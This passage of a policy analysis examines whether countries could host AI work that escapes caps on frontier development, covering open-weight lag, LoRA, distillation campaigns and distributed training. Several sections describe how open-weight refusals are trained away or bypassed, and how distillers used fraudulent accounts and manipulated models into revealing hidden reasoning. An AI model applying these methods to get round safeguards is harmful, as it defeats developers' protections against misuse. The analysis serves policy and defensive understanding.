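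Smaller RL runs are much easier to host. Under the same efficiency assumptions, a 10 MW site would take six to eighteen months to do Cursor's share of the work on Composer 2.5. Many countries have or could build a site of that size, but few have the staff.

Moving the RL abroad would defeat a cap on pretraining only if RL can make up for a smaller base model. Ord estimates that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining takes a millionfold increase in RL. If a government capped pretraining at 10^25 FLOP, a developer that pretrained a model at the cap and used 10^23 FLOP for RL would need 10^29 FLOP of RL to match a model pretrained with 10^27. That is 200 times the largest known run, and no haven could host it. But if better methods doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, a 1,000-fold increase to 10^26 FLOP would be enough, and several countries could soon host a run of that size.

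Ord's estimate is shaky, partly because one of the studies behind it measured board-game programs. The nearest real-world example is Composer 2.5, whose developer used several times as much compute for further training as went into the base model. It matched Opus 4.7 on two programming tests but fell well behind it on a third.

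## How far can a developer get with open-weight models?

Cursor built Composer on weights that Moonshot had pretrained and published. A developer in country B could start the same way. Downloading a model costs almost nothing and doesn't break a cap on training, because the pretraining took place elsewhere. How far the developer gets after that depends on its chips and staff, and on whether other companies keep publishing their weights.

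### What comes with the download

Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, uses 104 billion of its 2.78 trillion parameters for each token, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum. If Moonshot stored the weights as compactly as those of Kimi K2.6, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes. A developer could download them in roughly three hours over a one-gigabit connection and load them onto three servers with eight H100s each. The developer can then run the model without asking anyone's permission. It can also fine-tune the model cheaply for a particular job, or spend millions of dollars on more reinforcement learning.

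But the weights are only the end product of training. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included its full data recipe. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can therefore change it, but cannot repeat its pretraining with better data or a larger design. Licences can also impose conditions. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the model's licence puts commercial obligations on larger companies that sell access to it.

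Two developers can also get very different results from the same base model. Cognition's SWE-2, built on Kimi K3, scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company's own successor to Kimi K3. Both companies reported scores of about 58% for GPT-6 Astra, so their test setups were probably similar. Moonshot attributes its gains to much more post-training compute, but it may also have started from an earlier version of Kimi K3 that outsiders never received. A developer in a haven that offered only chips and downloadable weights would be more likely to match Cognition's result than Moonshot's.

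### Low-rank adaptation

Most of a model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), leaves each original matrix alone and trains a small addition to it:

New matrix = original matrix + (tall, narrow matrix × short, wide matrix)

Suppose the original has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67 million numbers. The tall matrix could have 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and the wide one 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Their product is as large as the original, but the two matrices together contain only 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The 16 is the rank, and it limits how complicated the change can be, because every row of the change has to be a mixture of the same 16 patterns. A change this limited is often enough, since a model that already writes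 good German doesn't need to relearn the language to write German insurance letters.

LoRA mainly saves memory. Ordinary fine-tuning typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which hold the weight and several numbers that the training algorithm uses to adjust it. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes, or fourteen H100s. With LoRA, the frozen weights need 140 gigabytes and the addition needs about 5, so two or three H100s are enough. The number of operations falls by only about a third, which would reduce the cost of the billion-token fine-tuning job from $1,000 to about $700. The finished addition is a file of about half a gigabyte, which a developer can send abroad in seconds.

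LoRA is less suitable for teaching a model a large new subject. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that it fell well short of ordinary fine-tuning for training models on large amounts of code and mathematics. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that it works better for RL, because each attempt provides so little information that even a small addition to the model can store it. But the developer still has to pay to generate all the attempts, so an RL run on the scale of Composer 2.5 would be expensive even with LoRA.

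### How far behind are open-weight models?

The usual way to answer this is to compare dates:

Lag = date the open weights became public − date a public closed model first reached the same score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this to an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Its score of 337 was on a par with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag is therefore shortest on the day a model is released, and a developer who has to rely on that model for several months will fall further behind.

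The lag is longer in hacking. In October 2026, Barry compared models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had 6–7 months earlier.

Earlier in the year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June. On short tasks that test a single hacking skill, it performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On longer exercises that require working through a simulated network, it performed like Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, a lag of seven months. AISI had measured a lag of 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

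Most comparisons of general ability give figures between these. Across many tests, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla calculated a lag of 4.4 months using data from METR, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight models can.

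| Comparison | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general ability, Amazon Ergo | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability, average for the year | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | length of tasks | 4.4 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

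### What the lag hides

All these comparisons use closed models that outsiders can test. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for three months before releasing it, the real lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December would have been six months instead of three. The published lags are therefore minimum estimates of how far open-weight models trail what AI companies can do in secret.

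The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared models on nine benchmarks with public questions and eight with private ones. Open-weight models were 4–6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on the private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, deliberately or by accident. Estimates for a single model can differ by much more. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024. SemiAnalysis says the same release brought open models level with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was by then more than a year old.

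A single figure also averages over very uneven abilities. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. But *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* notes that it scored 31.5% on ProgramBench, which requires models to rebuild whole programs, while a leading closed model scored 65.0%. The lag might hardly be noticeable to a developer who wants a coding assistant, but it might be crippling for one who wants a model to do AI research.

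Testing a model on release day also doesn't show what others could turn it into. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3's hacking ability, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was well below the newest frontier models. Three months later, Moonshot had raised the score on its own hacking test from 33.3% to 81% through further training. Anyone who had downloaded Kimi K3 in July had the same model to start from, although few had Moonshot's chips and skills.

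### Who controls the safeguards?

A downloaded copy of an open-weight model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it but lacks the developer's filters. For example, Z.ai described several layers of protection for GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). A downloaded copy lacks two of them, the systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work.

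The trained refusals are not secure either, because anyone with the weights can continue the training. Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves much of what it learned in pretraining intact, so further training can weaken the refusals without making the model less capable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) reports that existing safeguards of this kind usually resisted no more than a few dozen steps of training designed to undo them.

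Users can bypass some safeguards even without retraining the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64–100% of their simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which benefits from this comparison because it sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer. But developers of open-weight models can't fix such weaknesses in copies that people have already downloaded.

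A haven adds little technically to any of this. A person can weaken a model's safeguards with a few rented chips, even in a country that forbids it, and has little chance of being noticed. A haven would matter more to a company that wanted to sell the modified model openly.

### Removing dangerous material before release

If safeguards can be trained away, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous skills. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before publishing the weights, it removed cyberattack material from the RL tasks and from "mid-training", in which a developer trains a pretrained model further on selected data. It kept the general programming material. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid publishing the weights of a model that was better at hacking than any existing one.

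*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit flaws in real software.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

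The new training would have raised the score by 57 points, and removing the material reduced that gain by fewer than 10. The filtering did keep Moonshot's published model from outscoring DeepSeek's, but that makes little difference to an attacker, who can download DeepSeek's model instead.

One likely reason for the small effect is that exploiting a flaw mostly requires reading code, writing code and persisting through a long task, abilities that Moonshot wanted to keep because customers pay for them. Another likely reason is that Moonshot did not pretrain a new model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking. Moonshot's figures are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

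Experiments that filtered the pretraining data had larger effects. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, using automatic filters to remove text related to biological threats from the data. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without lowering their scores on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering held up over ten times better than safeguards added after pretraining. However, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 14 chip-hours and costs roughly $30, so the experiment provides little evidence about how filtering would hold up against an attacker with a much larger budget. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied with a request, for instance through a search tool.

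Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the model's other knowledge. Filtering also worked better on larger models. Their largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. This trend is encouraging, though all their models were tiny by frontier standards.

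Filtering therefore looks most promising for specialised knowledge that appears in recognisable texts, such as parts of biology, and least promising for skills such as hacking that grow out of ordinary programming. It also has to happen before or during pretraining, so the original developer decides whether to do it. Developers in a country that hosts only fine-tuning start with whatever gaps the publisher left in the model, while hosting pretraining would let them keep the dangerous material in the training data.

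### What if developers stop publishing?

A haven for fine-tuning relies on companies elsewhere to pay for pretraining and publish the weights, which they do for their own reasons. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that publishing the weights can make sense for such a company, since other firms can then host the model. If Moonshot had enough chips to serve everyone itself, it would have less reason to publish the weights of its best model.

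Safety concerns also put pressure on developers that publish weights. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights over safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was a first for a Chinese developer. In October 2026 China proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that generate malware, but *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* does not say whether the ban would cover published weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it.

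In November 2026 Alibaba launched its best model, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba says the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The company had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 while publishing many other models, so this is weak evidence of a wider retreat from open weights. But keeping the best models closed is a risk for projects such as K2 Think, the Emirati reasoning model built on Alibaba's published weights. Its next version might have to start from a weaker model or from another company's.

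If one company stopped releasing open-weight models, the damage would be limited as long as others continued. If all the Chinese developers stopped, a haven could switch to Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka places about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If everyone stopped, the existing models would still work but would become outdated. By Mozilla's figures, after a year without new open-weight models, the leading closed models could handle tasks about eight times as long as the best open-weight model could, compared with 1.7 times now.

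Further training could slow that decline. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out 100 days later. Moonshot thus matched about 131 days of closed developers' progress in 100 days without pretraining a new base. Nobody knows how many times a developer can repeat this with the same base, and Cognition gained much less from further training Kimi K3.

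Alternatively, the haven could host its own pretraining. Moonshot probably trained Kimi K3 on more text than Kimi K2, but if it used the same amount, the final run took about 10^25 FLOP, or 11 million chip-hours, and cost roughly $25 million. A 10 MW site could finish that run in under two months. With experiments included, at roughly the shares that Denain and Wu found, a newcomer would need $100–250 million for computing, plus researchers who know how to do the work. Several governments could afford that, but it is far beyond the budget of a company that had planned to spend $1,000 on fine-tuning.

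Suppose several governments capped frontier development and the closed developers stopped at their present level. If the cap didn't bind the companies that publish weights, and they kept up their recent pace, they would reach that level within about three to seven months, and anyone in a haven could then download their models.

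## Can a frontier model be copied through its outputs?

Even if a company keeps the weights of its best model secret, a developer in another country can open an account, ask the model questions and train its own model on the answers. This kind of distillation needs few chips and can pass on much of the original model's skill at particular tasks. But the developer has to start from a capable base model, and the company can close the developer's account.

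### Probabilities, answers and reasoning

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their student learned from the teacher's full probabilities. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give 90% to Canberra, 7% to Sydney and very little to Paris. The training algorithm adjusts the student to reduce this number:

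Loss = −Σ (teacher's probability of a token × log of student's probability of that token)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. The student therefore also learns which wrong answers are nearly right. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned from the teacher's probabilities which images of other digits looked slightly like a 3.

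Outsiders can rarely train a student model on a closed model's full probabilities, because the service returns only text and at most a few of the probabilities. If they ask for the capital of Australia and receive "Canberra", they train the student to make that token more likely, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The student could also learn that the model answers "Sydney" 7% of the time, but only if they sent the same question many times. Training on the full probabilities is more useful to developers who want smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

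Distillers now want the teacher's reasoning even more than its answers, because the reasoning shows the student how to reach an answer. Anthropic trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that the students scored 80.4% after training on the full reasoning and 71.8% after training on summaries of it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact reasoning in coding and defensive security.

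A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning.

### A worked example

In a small project published in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another model translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes. The table compares that project with two much larger collections, sized to match campaigns that Anthropic has attributed to MiniMax and Alibaba. It assumes 5,000 tokens per exchange, a price of $15 per million tokens, and 32 billion active parameters for the student models in the two larger cases.

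| Exchanges | Tokens collected | Usage fees | Chips to train the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25 million | $375 | $60 |
| 13 million | 65 billion | $1 million | $32,000 |
| 151 million | 755 billion | $11 million | $370,000 |

Even the largest collection would cost less than 1% of the $1.3 billion for a frontier training run, and the distiller also avoids many of the experiments needed to develop the teacher. The fees far exceed the cost of the chips, so access to the teacher matters more than hardware.

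Actual bills could be very different from those in the table. Exchanges with coding agents often use far more than 5,000 tokens, while someone who pays with a stolen card spends nothing. The table also leaves out the student's base model, which is free if the distiller downloads one. Pretraining a model like Kimi K3 instead would cost roughly $25 million for the final run alone.

### The campaigns of 2026

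Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The three developers allegedly got access through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed.

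MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about programming and tool use. Anthropic says it noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new one within 24 hours. DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, but it included requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a set of criteria.

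Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) added more companies and much larger numbers.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | disclosed in February | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | disclosed in February | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | disclosed in February | over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
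| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

Anthropic had already written to US lawmakers about Alibaba in June. According to Lawfare, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June in that letter. This period overlaps with the one covered by the later count, so the two figures can't be added.

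The September report also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors.

OpenAI has made similar accusations. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing that reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases.

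Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). US officials had confronted Chinese officials at a meeting in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. AsiaOne reports that they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

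### How strong is the evidence?

The accusations come from companies that compete with the accused, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for export controls, which it has long supported. Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, payment patterns and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence could identify a culprit, but outsiders cannot check it without the underlying records. OpenAI linked part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot but, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, offered no hard evidence.

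Even perfect records would mainly show that a company collected a model's answers. Measuring how much those answers improved the company's own model would require training the same base model with and without them. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which one person partly blamed on American safeguards, suggests that at least one developer was relying on distilled data.

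A model calling itself Claude or ChatGPT is weak evidence that it was copied from one of them, though people often cite it. The web is full of chatbot transcripts, and a model can pick up another's name from them during pretraining. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot and DeepSeek, the reply might also have come from Claude itself. A model that gives its own name may still have been copied, since a careful distiller can delete the teacher's name from the training data.

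### What does the student learn?

A model's style is the easiest part of it to copy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered well. Using a larger base model helped more than training on additional answers.

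Reasoning about problems with checkable answers transfers much better. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples from its own reasoning model. The reasoning model scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition, and the smaller models' scores depended heavily on their size.

| Student | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% |
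| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, trained by RL without a teacher | 47.0% |

Distillation therefore beat RL on the same base model by a wide margin, although a longer RL run might have narrowed the gap. The student models did better than those of 2023, probably because they learned from longer reasoning and started from stronger base models.

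It is less certain whether broad capability transfers. Anthropic says that copied reasoning improves a student model even in subjects the collected exchanges barely mention, including biology and hacking. The Reuters article carried by AsiaOne says that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. These claims could both be true, because better reasoning helps a student use what it knows without giving it much new knowledge. The 65 billion tokens in the worked example are only 0.4% of the text on which Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2, so nearly all of the student's knowledge has to come from its base model.

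Only part of a model's safety behaviour transfers to a model trained on its outputs. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers became less likely to write toxic text. But a distiller can leave refusals out of the training data, and distillation does not copy the original model's filters. Anthropic says its safeguards do not transfer to distilled models.

A teacher model can pass some traits to a student model through training data that seems unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a teacher model favour owls and had it generate lists of numbers. Students trained on those lists named owls as their favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models, so it is unlikely to transfer Claude's values to a Qwen model.

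### Why continued access matters

A developer can keep training on collected answers after its account is closed. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was the attraction for developers short of computing power, since a team can pay for a difficult answer once and train on it repeatedly. But the answers come from one version of the teacher model, so the student model misses later improvements. MiniMax's quick switch to the new Claude model suggests that distillers highly value the latest version.

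Stored answers also may not show the student how to recover from a mistake the teacher never made, whereas a live teacher could grade or correct the attempt. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says distillation helps China's AI developers follow even faster. To overtake the teacher, a developer has to add something of its own, such as further RL.

### Defences

The first defence is to restrict access. When Anthropic sees signs of abuse, it can require an account holder to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. It has kept its Mythos models from the general public and says it has not observed distillation attempts against them.

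Developers also look for patterns across accounts, because a data analysis request that is unremarkable on its own becomes suspicious when hundreds of linked accounts send tens of thousands of near-identical ones. Anthropic reports that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. Its automatic classifiers wrongly flag fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand. Since late September it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so repeated attempts cost money.

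Finally, developers hide the model's reasoning and show customers a summary. Distillers had changed earlier parts of conversations to make Claude reveal more, and Anthropic restricts such changes for its newest models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes using model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement together. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. Outside attackers may find methods that those tests did not include.

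In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence of a fall of around 90–99% in the data distillers collected. Even a 99% cut to a campaign like Alibaba's would leave 1.5 million exchanges, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its student models. Distillers can also switch to an easier target. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to copy hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

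These defences also affect honest customers. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. Anthropic acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons to edit an earlier conversation, and some have had to change their software. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it so they can notice when an agent is going wrong. Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid requests from distillers.

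### The law in late 2026

Distillation itself is not illegal, as AsiaOne notes, but it can break a contract. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing models without permission. To enforce these terms, the developer must identify the company behind the accounts that collected the outputs and find a court that can make it pay. Copyright offers little help in the United States, where it protects only works with a human author. A trade-secret claim is more plausible for a model's hidden reasoning than for answers the developer sold to customers.

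Fake identities and stolen cards are another matter. They can be crimes even where training on the answers is lawful.

The US government has so far accused distillers more than it has punished them. In July, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual-property theft, and in September US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put the developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, over these accusations, and the executive branch had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation.

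Anthropic argues that export controls on chips also limit distillation, because distillation at scale takes advanced hardware. Pretraining a good base model and RL do need such hardware, but training on the answers needs very little of it. In the 13-million-exchange example, training on the answers takes about 14,000 chip-hours. The 760 or so chips allowed without a licence under the November rule could finish it in 18 hours.

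### What would a haven add?

Courts that refuse to enforce terms of service would offer distillers little extra protection. American developers already struggle to sue companies in China, and they mainly respond by closing accounts, which doesn't require a court. If distillers gathered in country B, OpenAI and Anthropic could demand more proof of identity from customers there or stop serving the country.

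A distiller might benefit more from appearing to be in a country with many genuine users than from lenient laws. Most of the 5,380 accounts in the network that Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where Anthropic has many genuine customers. A distiller would be easier to spot in a haven with few other users. Weak privacy law could still help by letting local companies record their users' conversations with American models and sell them as training data.

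A haven could also host both teacher and student if the teacher were an open-weight model. The distiller could then use the original method, which trains the student on the teacher's full output probabilities, and would have no account for a provider to close. Generating the 65 billion tokens with Kimi K3 on rented chips running at 5% of their peak speed would cost about $170,000, compared with $1 million in fees for the closed model. But anyone who can do this already has Kimi K3, so the usual gain is a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

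If country A capped frontier development, distillers in B could keep copying the models that A's companies sold. They could not copy models that those companies never built, and they would find it very hard to copy models that the companies used only internally.

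## Can one model be trained across several countries?

A country without enough electricity for a frontier training run could share one with other countries. Developers already split reinforcement learning across countries. Cursor, for example, trained its Composer 2 model on attempts at tasks that it generated in both the United States and Europe. Pretraining is harder to divide, because the sites have to keep combining their updates to the model. Several groups have pretrained models over the internet, some with chips on different continents, but the largest of these runs used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest known run.

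### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The simplest way to split pretraining across sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch of text. It then uses the model's errors on that text to calculate an update for every parameter. The sites average their updates and apply the average to every copy, so they all begin the next step with identical weights.

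Suppose two sites train a model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each site has 140 gigabytes of updates to send at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, the link between them has to carry, in each direction:

140 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 seconds = 112 gigabits per second

A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that speed, one exchange of updates between sites would take more than five hours. But if the sites exchanged updates only once every 100 training steps, they would need about 1.1 gigabits per second, which a good business connection can provide.

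Larger models need faster links. A mixture-of-experts model has to exchange updates for all its parameters, not just the active ones, so a model the size of Kimi K2.5 would need about 1.7 terabits per second at the same pace. Distance matters much less, since 10,000 km adds only about a tenth of a second to a ten-second step.

Inside each site, the chips have to communicate far more often. Developers spread each copy of a large model over many chips, which pass intermediate results to one another throughout every step. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes links of hundreds of gigabytes per second within a server and tens between servers, with delays of a few millionths of a second. Light travels about 200 metres through fibre in a millionth of a second, so distant sites cannot match those delays. Developers who split a run across sites therefore usually keep each copy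 of the model within one site.

In ordinary training, every chip also has to wait for the slowest one. While training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. More sites and longer cables mean more equipment that can fail.

### Exchanging updates less often

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". All the sites start with the same weights. Each trains its own copy on its own data for many steps, then works out how far its weights have moved. The sites average these changes:

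New shared weights = old shared weights + average of the sites' changes

If a weight starts at 0.50 and two sites move it to 0.56 and 0.52, the average change is +0.04 and both sites continue from 0.54. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries part of the changes from earlier rounds into the next one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that using momentum produced much better models than plain averaging. Epoch AI reports that the original researchers let the copies train separately for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of performance, which cut communication 500-fold.

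The sites still had to pause training to send all their changes at once. Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, divides the weights into pieces and exchanges one piece at a time while training continues. It also sends each number in fewer bits.

Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google announced in April 2026, lets the sites train at different speeds. Each site sends pieces of its weights to a central program called the syncer, which combines whatever has arrived and returns the result. Sites that have processed more text have more influence on that result. If a site breaks down, the others keep training, and it can rejoin later.

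Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds. When the chips were divided into eight independent groups, they spent 88% of their time on useful work. In ordinary training, they spent 58%, even when the system could drop the failed parts and continue on the rest.

Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2–5 gigabits per second, according to its announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). For a simulated run across eight data centres, Google put the required bandwidth at 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

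Researchers are also trying to train models without keeping every site's copy identical. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces part of the full exchange between sites with approximate mixing, which tolerates delays and failed connections better. It has been tested on models with up to about a billion parameters.

### How much efficiency do the sites lose?

The copies diverge between exchanges, and some of what they learn separately does not combine well. Epoch AI calculates from a 2025 study that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single site to produce an equally good model.

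Google's newer results are more encouraging. Decoupled DiLoCo, using eight groups of chips, matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and its results relative to ordinary training improved as the models grew. In the experiments behind Google's announcement, it averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for ordinary training.

These tests were tiny by frontier standards. The most heavily trained model in the paper's comparisons had 5 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. That took 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used in the largest known run. A developer about to spend more than a billion dollars would probably want evidence from a much larger test.

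### One company linking its own campuses

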